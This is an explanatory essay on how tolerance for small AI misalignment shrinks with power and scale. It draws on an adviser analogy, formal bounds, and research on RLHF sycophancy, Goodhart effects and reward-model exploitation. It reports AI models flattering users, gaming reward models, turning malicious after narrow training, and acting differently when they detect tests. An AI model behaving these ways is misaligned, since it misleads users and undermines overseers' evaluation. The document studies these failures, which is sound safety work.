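# Why tolerance for small misalignment shrinks as an agent's power and scale grow

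## What small misalignment is, and what keeps it harmless in one person

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what the people it serves or affects want. People and organisations can be misaligned too. Hardly anyone shares every aim of an employer, a client or a neighbour, and most of these differences do little damage. Some researchers worry that differences of the same size could do great damage in an advanced AI system, because the damage also depends on how much the system can change, how many people it reaches, how quickly it acts and who can stop it. The practical problem is judging how much misalignment people can accept in a system of a given power and scale.

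### An adviser who likes to please

A financial adviser may want her clients to do well but care slightly too much about pleasing them. Suppose a client has 30% of his savings in his employer's shares and speaks warmly of the firm. She ought to tell him to sell most of the shares, because if the firm fails he may lose his job and those savings at the same time. Instead, she mentions diversification, sees him frown, and drops the subject. She hasn't lied to him, but his savings remain somewhat riskier than they should be. In most years, this does him no harm.

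Real advisers do something close to this. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2010), Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar had trained auditors visit advisers in the Boston area, posing as customers with retirement savings of roughly $50,000 or $100,000. Some auditors held 30% of their portfolio in a sector fund that had just done well, and others held 30% in their employer's stock. Others held only certificates of deposit, or already had an efficient mix of bonds and low-fee index funds. Advisers broadly supported the trend-chasers in the sector fund and urged the holders of the efficient portfolio to change it. They neither encouraged nor actively discouraged holding employer stock. *The Market for Financial Advice* suggests that an adviser who criticized a client's employer might have lost credibility.

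That last result is the study's best evidence that advisers wanted to please clients, since selling the stock would have helped the client and earned the adviser fees. Commissions are a simpler explanation for much of the other bad advice. Advisers suggested an actively managed fund in nearly half the visits and an index fund in only 7.5%. Schoar's team later added visits, bringing the total to about 1,130. According to *Retail Investors Often Get Biased Financial Advice, Study Finds* in Institutional Investor, the team concluded that advisers adjusted to each client's biases instead of giving "textbook advice".

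So the flaw is common, but it does limited harm, partly because an adviser weighs few options. Suppose she picks the option with the highest V + wP, where V is the option's value to the client and P is the pleasure it gives him, both in pounds, and w is a small weight. The value of her pick can fall short of the best option's value by at most w times the gap in P between the two. Otherwise, the best option would have scored higher and she would have picked it. With w at 0.1 and a gap of £2,000, the client loses at most £200. The gap in P stays modest among a handful of ordinary funds because none is far more pleasing than the rest.

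She also serves few people. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, surveyed more than 4,100 advice firms in 2025 and put the typical adviser's load at 150 clients with £250,000 each, or £37.5 million in total. Suppose, for illustration, that her eagerness to please costs clients 0.2% of their assets a year. Each client then loses £500 a year, and all 150 together lose £75,000. She also works at human speed. A consultation in the Boston audit took about an hour, so a new bad habit reaches her clients one meeting at a time, over weeks or months, and a sceptical colleague or spouse may object before it has reached everyone.

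Other people can also stop her. Her employer may read her files. Firms in the FCA survey reported reviewing around 30% of files on new or replacement advice and around 20% of those on ongoing advice. Clients can take her to court if they lose money through unsuitable advice, or move to a competitor if they are dissatisfied. All of these checks can fail. Some firms reviewed no files for certain types of advice, and large firms reviewed a smaller share of their ongoing advice files than small firms did.

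Competition is probably the weakest of these checks against this flaw, and it may even make it worse. Mullainathan and colleagues point out that if investors cannot tell good advice from bad, even a well-meaning adviser may have to abandon low-fee products to stay in business. By the same logic, clients who enjoy agreement will move towards advisers who agree with them. The checks do limit the damage fairly well. An adviser who put a client's savings into an obvious fraud because the client was excited about it would soon face discipline from her employer, and then legal action.

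A small bias is therefore harmless only in the sense that one adviser who has it causes a small loss. If a whole trade shares the bias, its clients can lose a great deal in total, and each adviser's limited reach does not limit that total.

### Misalignment and tolerance

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions to bring about results, such as a person, an organisation or an AI system. The adviser's *misalignment* is the difference between what she pursues and what her clients want. She pursues their welfare plus a little too much of their approval. That goal is a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for the values that ought to guide her. *Optimization power* is how strongly an agent can shift the world towards outcomes that score highly by its own standard. The adviser has little, because she can only nudge some portfolios.

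*Tolerance* is the largest misalignment for which expected loss stays within a stated limit. Write m for the agent's misalignment and s for its position, meaning its power, its reach, its speed and the checks on it. If L is the loss that results, the tolerance is the largest m for which

E[L(m, s)] ≤ ℓ,

where E denotes the expected value and ℓ is the limit. Putting a number on m is a problem of its own, as is combining the parts of s into a calculation. But the formula already separates two things that discussions of AI risk often run together. Misalignment belongs to the agent's values. Tolerance belongs to its position, together with whatever limit people have set.

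Suppose a firm turns the adviser's judgement into software, with her eagerness to please unchanged, and sells it to every advice client in the UK. The FCA puts these clients' combined assets at about £1 trillion, so the same 0.2% loss would come to £2 billion a year. If the limit was £75,000 in total, the loss per pound of assets would have to be about 27,000 times smaller to stay within it.

A fair objection to any argument from scale alone is that each client still loses only £500, and the benefits of her advice have grown along with the harm. If the limit is per client, the promotion changes nothing in this simple calculation. A limit on the total makes more sense when the losses interact, for example when every client buys the same fund in the same week, or when no adviser with a different view remains to give a second opinion. Anyone who states a tolerance has to say whether it applies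 to each client or to the total.

An agent's values and its position are not entirely separate either, because an agent that wants more influence may act to gain it and so change its position.

Writers who disagree sharply about AI risk agree that some error is tolerable in principle. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that an AI system that optimized the long-term future extremely hard would need almost exactly the right values, but he denies that anyone needs to build one. In his view, a system that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to go rogue has far more "error tolerance", even if its motives are rather strange. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. Yet *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page in the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No" and says that a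 builder who understood the system well enough could leave some room for error. It also argues that a "mostly aligned" AI need not produce mostly good outcomes, because a system can behave well 95% of the time today for reasons that will not hold later. The writers disagree about how much error is tolerable in the systems people are likely to build, and about whether a system will stay in the position its builders intended for it.

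A powerful AI system can differ from the adviser in four ways. It may optimize much harder, searching so many options that it finds some that score very well on its proxy but are bad for people. It may run as millions of copies that share the same bias. It may act faster than people can notice a flaw, understand it and stop it. It may also escape the checks that restrain an adviser, such as law, rivals and the need for other people's help.

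### Where a language model's values come from

There is some reason to expect the values of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to differ only slightly from human values, because of how developers train them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of mostly human writing. To predict how a story or an argument will continue, it has to model the people in it, including their beliefs and desires, so it becomes able to simulate many characters. In post-training, developers reward answers they like and discourage answers they dislike. On this account, post-training mainly selects and refines one character, the assistant that users talk to.

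This shared origin makes a large overlap with human values likely. Carlsmith notes that a model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers try to instil them in post-training, so the concepts are available to shape its motives. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the first half of that claim. It reports that pre-training alone gives models separate internal directions for all five kinds of moral concern in moral foundations theory, a psychological account of human morality, and that post-training selectively rewires this structure rather than creating it. The second half is harder to establish, because a model could represent a value without acting on it, just as a con man understands honesty but still deceives people. Carlsmith also thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look alien to anyone who really understood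 them.

The process also leaves differences, and one of them is the adviser's own flaw. In a common form of post-training, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that earn a high predicted reward. Raters tend to like agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that when a user holds a false belief, light training of this kind makes the model more likely to endorse it if

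E[r | agree] − E[r | correct] > 0,

that is, if the average reward r is higher for answers that agree with the user than for answers that correct him. To see how often this happens, they took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreement earned the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correction, which is about what one would expect from raters who care about the truth and also somewhat too much about being agreeable.

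Other differences come from the mixture of opinions in the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They trained three fairly small open models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying each group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. On questions covered in training, all five training sequences they tried exaggerated the imbalance. For example, a model trained on a set with 70% of its answers from one group would typically side with that group more than 70% of the time. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training data, the models still moved towards the group that supplied most of the answers, though less.

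Training for one good quality can also weaken another. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, first trained models to be compassionate towards animals, then trained them further in either helpfulness or coding. On English test questions about compassion, the helpfulness group scored 32 percentage points lower than the coding group, though nobody had intended to make it less compassionate.

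Developers do not claim to have this under control. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's training methods "imperfect and imprecise". The case for overlap may also weaken with time. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* raises the worry that longer and more intensive post-training will make systems less like the human characters they started from.

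A narrow change in training can also produce a large change in values. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it went on to express a desire to harm people. Their explanation is that the model has learned from human text that someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too. When the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests to ask openly for insecure code, the broader malice did not appear.

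## Stating how far an agent's values differ from ours

The tolerance formula includes a figure for misalignment, m, which can reasonably be calculated in more than one way. Suppose people compare an AI system's values with their own on a million possible outcomes. The system agrees with them on every outcome except one, a disaster, which it ranks above all the others. The share of outcomes it gets wrong is tiny, but its one error could hardly be larger. So "small misalignment" is undefined until someone chooses a measure. Under some measures, a small misalignment stays safe however powerful the agent becomes, while under others it can lead to the worst possible outcome.

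### Values that are close everywhere

Let f(x) be the value people place on an outcome x, and g(x) the value the agent places on it. Suppose the two differ by at most ε at every possible outcome. If x* is the best outcome by people's standard and y is the best by the agent's, then

f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ g(x*) − ε ≥ f(x*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because f and g are never more than ε apart. The middle step holds because the agent rates y at least as highly as x*. The agent's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best available outcome. The proof doesn't depend on optimization power, so the bound is the same whether the agent searches ten options or a billion. If people can accept a loss of ℓ on a choice, their tolerance by this measure is at least ℓ/2 at any level of power.

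The £200 limit on what the financial adviser's eagerness to please can cost a client is an example of this bound. If the pleasure P is between £0 and £2,000, her score V + wP exceeds the true value by at most £200. Subtracting £100 from every score wouldn't change her choices, so her values are in effect within £100 of the client's everywhere. The limit would hold even if she searched every investment, as long as P never exceeded £2,000.

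The bound holds however hard the agent searches, but the loss it allows grows with the stakes. On a scale from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for the best, an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of 2% of everything at stake. That loss is trivial if the agent orders lunch but serious if it runs a health service.

*Bounding Goodhart's Law*, an online post, extends the result to agents that take many decisions in a row. It also shows that a weaker condition is enough. The agent need only avoid underrating the outcomes that a good course of action would reach and overrating the outcomes that it will itself reach. A reader objects in a reply that even this much closeness is unrealistic. People are more likely to know that the average error is low over some set of cases, such as the plans a human might think of, while a few cases outside that set have very large errors. A maximizing agent may well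 choose one of those cases.

*STARC* (2023), a paper on distances between reward functions, sets the useful standard that a small distance should guarantee a small loss even in the worst case. The largest gap between f and g meets this standard, but the share of outcomes on which they disagree does not.

### Values that are wrong in a few places

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, work out how badly that second kind of measure can fail. They imagine researchers who train an agent until its values pass some test of closeness to human values, and then let it optimize the world with ever greater power k. At k = 0 the agent changes nothing. As k grows without limit, all the probability gathers on outcomes that the agent rates at or near its maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which starts from a probability p(x) for each outcome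 and turns it into

P_k(x) = p(x)e^{kg(x)} / Σ_y p(y)e^{kg(y)}.

Cross and colleagues call g *η-catastrophic* if, for every starting distribution and every optimizer of this general kind, the expected human value ends up no higher than η as k grows. If η is the lowest value f takes, they call g simply *catastrophic*.

Their simplest test applies to a world with N possible outcomes, each with a value between 0 and 1. The agent passes if g differs from f on at most a share β of them. Suppose people don't value all outcomes equally and regard none as perfect, so that f(x) < 1 throughout. Then a catastrophic g can pass the test if and only if

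β ≥ 1/N.

A tolerance that leaves room for one mistake is enough to allow a catastrophic g, such as one that equals f everywhere except at the worst outcome, where its value is 1.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches. Each switch sends a train straight on or makes it turn, and setting both to turn causes a crash.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
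|---|---|---|
| Both trains straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four. Starting from equal chances for each setting, the Boltzmann formula gives these results:

| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value if the agent had no error |
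|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The flawed agent does about as well as chance at k = 1 but crashes the trains almost every time at k = 50, even though its values are the same.

With 20 switches there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings, so an agent can agree with people on 99.9999% of them and still have one fatal error. Inspectors who tried 10,000 different settings at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it, and they would have to try about 996,000 for a 95% chance. Suppose, for illustration, that people and the agent both value every other setting at 0.5. A weak agent with k = 10 then picks the fatal setting about once in 7,000 tries, while an agent with k = 50 picks it more than 99.99% of the time.

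People who would be content with many different outcomes have more protection. If f takes at least three different values and gives some outcomes a perfect score of 1, a catastrophic g can pass if and only if

β ≥ (number of perfect outcomes + 1)/N.

Such a g has to underrate every perfect outcome, because otherwise some optimizer could choose one, and it also has to overrate the worst outcome. If half the million settings were perfect, the agent would have to be wrong about just over half of all settings. This is reassuring largely because of how the terms are defined. An agent that rates one crash the same as each of the 524,288 perfect settings doesn't count as catastrophic, even though some optimizers would choose the crash. The result also depends on ratings being capped at 1. If the agent could rate the crash at 1.1, a single error would again be enough.

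A more forgiving test ignores small errors. Outcomes now fill a continuous space, the cube [0,1]ⁿ, where n is the number of ways in which the world can vary. Both value functions are continuous and run from 0 to 1. Testers draw outcomes at random from a continuous distribution, and the agent passes if

Pr[|g(x) − f(x)| > α] < β.

α is the margin of error that testers overlook, and β limits how often the agent may exceed it. Cross and colleagues prove that for every f, and for every α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic g passes. They build g by trimming the top and bottom of f slightly and adding two thin spikes. One rises to 1 at a point where f is 0, and the other points downward elsewhere so that g still runs from 0 to 1. If the spikes are thin enough, the chance of sampling them stays below β, but an agent with enough power ends up at the tip of the upward spike. There f and g differ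 by 1, so ε is 1 and the 2ε bound gives no guarantee.

Cross and colleagues concede that a function with such a spike is "not particularly natural". That is a fair point, but it weakens as the number of dimensions, n, grows. With n = 20, a ball wide enough to touch every face of the cube fills only about one part in 40 million of its volume. So an error can extend a long way in every direction, and uniform random samples will still almost never land in it.

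### Caring about the same things at different rates

Perhaps it would be enough for the agent to care about everything people care about. Suppose human value is f = U(L₁, …, Lₙ), where L₁, …, Lₙ are attributes of the world, such as health, freedom and beauty, and U is continuous and rises with each attribute. The agent's value function, g = V(L₁, …, Lₙ), also rises with each attribute, but the agent may trade them off differently. This assumption excludes agents that ignore any of the attributes.

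The relevant outcomes are those on the *Pareto frontier*, where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues show that, when the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic g of this type exists if and only if some point s* on the frontier has

U(s*) ≤ η.

The worst such agent brings about whichever point on the frontier people like least. Their example is a restaurant agent that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some function that increases with both is highest when the agent spends its whole budget on quantity and none on satisfaction.

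How much people lose depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose people's value function is f = 2a + b and the agent's is g = a + 2b. If a and b must share a budget of 10 units, people would choose a = 10 and get a value of 20, but the agent chooses b = 10, which gives people a value of 10. If the frontier is instead a quarter circle, a² + b² = 100, the best people can get is about 22.4, and the agent's choice gives them 17.9. They then lose a fifth of the best possible value instead of half.

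The theorem's main weakness as an argument about small misalignment is that it puts no limit on how far the agent's rates of exchange may be off. If g were 2a + 1.1b, with a and b never above 10, it would differ from f by at most 1 anywhere, and the 2ε argument would cap the loss at 1 out of 20. Wrong weights are common. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, describes someone who has no idea how much each of two features matters and simply adds them up. But the harm depends on how wrong the weights are and on what is feasible. An agent that cares about all the right things will at least end up on the frontier, where it wastes nothing. Complete catastrophe requires the feasible region to have a point that is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other, which Cross and colleagues again consider unnatural.

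These theorems establish that catastrophic value functions can pass a test, but not that training is likely to produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. To estimate that likelihood, they would need a probability for each value function that training might produce. They consider assuming that training favours simple functions, but simplicity depends on the reference computer used to measure it, and a suitable choice of computer can make a given function's probability as high or as low as one likes. Tolerance depends on expected loss, and the theorems supply only a worst case. The known flaws of language models, such as a mild preference for agreeing with users, look broad and shallow, which is some reason for hope, although a thin spike would be much harder to notice.

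### Treating means as ends

Some small errors have a more ordinary cause than a spike, such as mistaking a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but it will keep serving vegetables if it thinks she wants them for their own sake.

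Their main example has three states. An agent in the common state earns nothing. Each time it tries to move, it has a small probability q of reaching a stepping stone, where it earns −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where it earns M before returning to the common state. If M is 20 and q is 0.01, an agent that always tries to move spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one at the stepping stone and one at the goal. It earns an average of 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest rate possible.

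Now suppose the agent's proxy gives the stepping stone a reward of 1 instead of −1. This reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, and the rest of the proxy is correct. Under the proxy, an agent that always moves earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while an agent that stays at the stepping stone earns 1 per step. So the agent stays there and never reaches the goal again. By people's standard, it earns −1 per step, which is the lowest any behaviour could earn.

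Marklund and colleagues then define how strongly a proxy confuses means with ends. Let r be the true reward and V* the value of being in each state once the future rewards it leads to are counted. Up to a change of scale, the proxy is

(1 − δ)r + δV*,

where δ is the degree of confusion. They prove that for any fixed δ above zero, however small, the agent gets stuck at the stepping stone if M is large enough and q is small enough. Their formulas also show how the threshold moves. With M = 20 and q = 0.01, the agent gets stuck once δ passes about 6%. If the goal pays 200 and q is 0.001, about 0.6% is enough. People can accept roughly a tenth as much confusion in the second environment as in the first.

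This is consistent with the 2ε bound. The proxy with the reward of 1 is wrong by 2 at the stepping stone, so the bound allows a loss of up to 4 per step, and the actual loss is about 1.19. The agent wins the prize of 20 only once in 102 steps, so an error of 2 is about ten times the best average reward.

Real training could plausibly produce this confusion. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people judge only what happens in each clip, but they may also consider where it leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do consider this and each clip shows a single step, the method learns V* instead of r in the limit of unlimited data. They also point to an experiment by Ibarz and others, who used a learned reward to train an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb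 a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed at the top rung indefinitely.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real cases. They expect trouble where the agent can't often revisit the real goal but can easily repeat a step towards it. One hypothetical case is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose proxy rewards it each time a patient briefly resists a compulsion. It might keep prompting these short abstentions and never build up to the longer ones a cure requires. They add that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this, though the therapist might then get stuck on another step.

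### What researchers can measure in a real model

Nobody can write down f or g for a real language model, so researchers often give models surveys designed for people. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 questions from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, and compared its answers with average answers from 90 countries. He chose questions on which countries disagree most, on topics such as religion, gender and democracy, and asked each one five times. He also rewrote the questions as requests for advice. For example, he replaced a question about homosexuality with a message from a parent whose son had just come out.

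Claude's pattern of answers was closest to those of Germany (a correlation of 0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th, and Libya was the least similar at 0.28. Yet on 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude fell outside the range of all 90 national averages. It answered 10 out of 10 every time on whether homosexuality is justifiable, while the highest national average was 9.02. When users asking for advice said they were writing from one of 12 countries, the substance of the advice hardly changed. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave very similar survey answers.

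The same data make Claude look close to Germany by one measure and more extreme than any country by another. The second result is less striking than it sounds, because a national average blends many different people and so almost never reaches the end of a scale. One person who firmly supports gay rights may well answer 10. Pourdavood warns that ceiling effects may exaggerate the extremity and that his findings apply only to divisive topics. Distance from a national average is also not the same as misalignment, which depends on whom the system serves or affects. The same advice could be close to the values of a user in Sweden and far from those of a user in Bangladesh.

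Survey results can also depend heavily on method. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested four small open models and measured the mean squared gap between their answers and human averages. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and he sampled its responses at random, its gap from American answers was 0.022, about the size of the gaps between Western countries. When the same model always chose its likeliest next word, the gap rose to 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. He also compared how opinions are linked. People who want a larger role for religion, for instance, tend to hold certain views about motherhood too. Even in the version closer to American answers, the model's links between opinions differed from those of Americans by more than any two of the countries he compared differ from each other. Questions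 about concrete decisions may give steadier results. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed models' descriptions of their own values by 9.3% on average, but their decisions in scenarios by only 2.5%.

Better surveys would still cover very few outcomes. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes a larger comparison that collected 21,008 responses from four newer models, but on only 101 questions. If testers drew three million outcomes at random and found no disagreement, they could be 95% confident that the agent was wrong about fewer than one in a million. A catastrophic value function can still meet that bound, because it limits only the share of outcomes the agent gets wrong. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, adds that no finite set of behavioural tests can single out a system's underlying values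 if the system may act differently when it detects a test.

To show that values are close everywhere, testers would have to assume something about the outcomes they did not test, for example that neither f nor g changes quickly from one outcome to the next. A fine enough grid of tests would then bound ε. But with 20 ways for the world to vary and only ten points along each, the grid would have 10²⁰ points. Testers could save effort by concentrating on the outcomes the agent would bring about, since overrating an outcome does no harm if the agent never reaches it. Those outcomes change as the agent gains power, though. On the railway with 20 switches, an agent would almost never choose the fatal setting during testing at k = 10, but would almost always choose it at k = 50.

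## Working out what stronger optimization does to a small mismatch

Cross and colleagues' railway agent had a single extreme error, but more ordinary errors can also do more harm as optimization gets stronger, in at least three ways. A wider search turns up more options that the agent overrates. An agent that cares about only part of what people value takes resources from the rest. And an agent that can steer the world into unfamiliar states relies on its objective in situations that nobody considered when writing it.

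### Picking the highest score

A firm that interviews 200 people and hires the one who did best will probably get a good employee, but probably one a little less good than the interview suggested, because the top performer out of 200 is likely to have had a lucky day. The same thing happens to any agent that chooses by an imperfect score. Let V be an option's true value and X the agent's error, so that the agent sees the score U = V + X. When it picks the option with the highest U, it favours high X as well as high V.

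Suppose V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X is independent of V and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The variance of U is then 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and an option's expected true value, given its score, is

E[V | U] = U/1.25 = 0.8U.

Let a(n) be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of n scores averages √1.25 × a(n), so the agent's pick has an expected true value of 0.8 × √1.25 × a(n), or about 0.894a(n), compared with a(n) for an agent that saw V directly.

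| Options searched | Best true value | True value of the agent's pick | Shortfall | Largest error (standard deviation) that keeps the shortfall to 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.35 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

The agent captures about 89% of the value that perfect selection would, whether it searches ten options or a million. If people limit the acceptable loss to a share of the best possible result, their tolerance for mismatch doesn't shrink as the search grows. If they limit it to a fixed amount, such as 0.16, their tolerance falls slowly, by almost half as the search grows 100,000-fold. The stronger agent is still much better to have, since its pick is worth 4.35 instead of 1.38.

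There is some evidence that language models behave roughly like this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model post-training as a choice among independent normal draws, guided by pairwise comparisons. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is how far optimization may move the model from its original behaviour, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the term that contains M, harder optimization cannot raise this ceiling, and only more data can. Doubling the ceiling at that point takes roughly the fourth power of the data.

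To test this, they used a large reward model in place of human preferences and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The smaller models then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each prompt. The highest true reward they reached rose with √log M, as the theory predicts, and the fitted curves explained 95–99% of the variation. A reward model's preferences are more consistent than those of a large group of people, so the fit may be looser in practice.

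### When extreme errors are common

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop doing so once someone optimizes it. This effect does little damage in the normal-distribution example, but the result is very different if extreme errors are more common than a normal distribution allows.

Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

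e^{tx} Pr(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

Suppose X still has a standard deviation of 0.5 but now follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the chance that it exceeds a large x falls only as 1/x³. With ten options, huge errors are rare and the agent does about as well as before. With a million, the largest error is typically around 34, while the largest true value is only about 5. The agent almost always picks an option with a huge error, and the true value of its pick averages about 0.1, compared with 0 for a random choice.

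Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider the options that score above some threshold and raise the threshold without limit. If error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value, the average true value of these options falls back to the average for all options. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, their average true value rises without limit. "Catastrophic Goodhart" means that optimizing achieves nothing, not necessarily that it leaves people worse off than before.

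A common safeguard fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalize it for drifting from its original behaviour, measured by the *KL divergence*, which grows as the model makes originally unlikely outputs more likely. Suppose the chance that the reward model's error exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. A language model could behave as it originally did 99.9% of the time and otherwise produce outputs with errors above 10,000. Its average score would rise by about 15, but the divergence would be only about 0.02, compared with about 1.4 for picking the best of ten responses. If the errors were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same strategy would produce a divergence of about 50,000, because the original model would almost never produce such outputs.

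So two reward models with the same typical error can need very different limits on optimization. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models of the time, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. A model that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

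That is reassuring about those two models, but it provides little evidence about rewards based on real-world outcomes. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed. A developer could cap a trading agent's reward to remove the tail, but the agent would then have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

The method of optimization matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that picking the best of n responses avoids the severe form of the problem for an intermediate class of tails. The expected score then grows at most as a power of log n, so the agent cannot reach an enormous score with a tiny change in behaviour. This result doesn't cover tails like 1/x³, and a limit on the score doesn't guarantee that the chosen response is good.

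### When bad options have the largest errors

Everything so far assumes that errors are independent of value. Kwa and colleagues admit that this probably fails in practice, and they give a simple example of what can happen when it does. Let V be standard normal. For middling options, with V between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. All other options have no error. The error averages zero at every level of V and has a light tail, but as the threshold rises, the average true value of the options above it goes to 0, because far more of them are mediocre options with large positive errors than excellent ones.

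Right and wrong answers can show the same pattern. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study a language model that writes n answers to a question and submits the one that a reward model scores highest. Suppose right answers have scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, and both sets of scores are normal. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy at first improves as n grows and eventually falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

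n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If the larger standard deviation is 1.125 instead, n* is about 80 trillion. A difference in spread that few testers would notice can therefore determine whether extra search helps or hurts at any realistic scale.

Dependence can also make optimization harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They find that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that value and error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and value varies more than error,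 stronger optimization still raises true value without limit, even if they are correlated.

Their heavy-tailed example is much worse. True value averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², options that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. With a heavier tail of 1/x^1.5, the average is about 0.001. The lighter tail does more damage here because an error of 100 is a stronger sign that the option is worthless.

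Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on true reward in real reward models as well. Earlier experiments found that strong optimization against small reward models lowers true reward, which light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't cause. The dependence may arise because the features that earn unduly high scores from a reward model, such as confident padding, also make an answer worse.

### Taking resources from what the proxy omits

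An agent that measures everything in its objective perfectly may still do harm because the objective is incomplete. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) assume, as Cross and colleagues do, that people's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but their agent's proxy counts only some of them. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum value.

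If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute it ignores will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the agent could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on an attribute it does count, so the state wouldn't be final. This doesn't require any ill will towards the ignored attributes, and the argument holds for any optimization method that maximizes the proxy.

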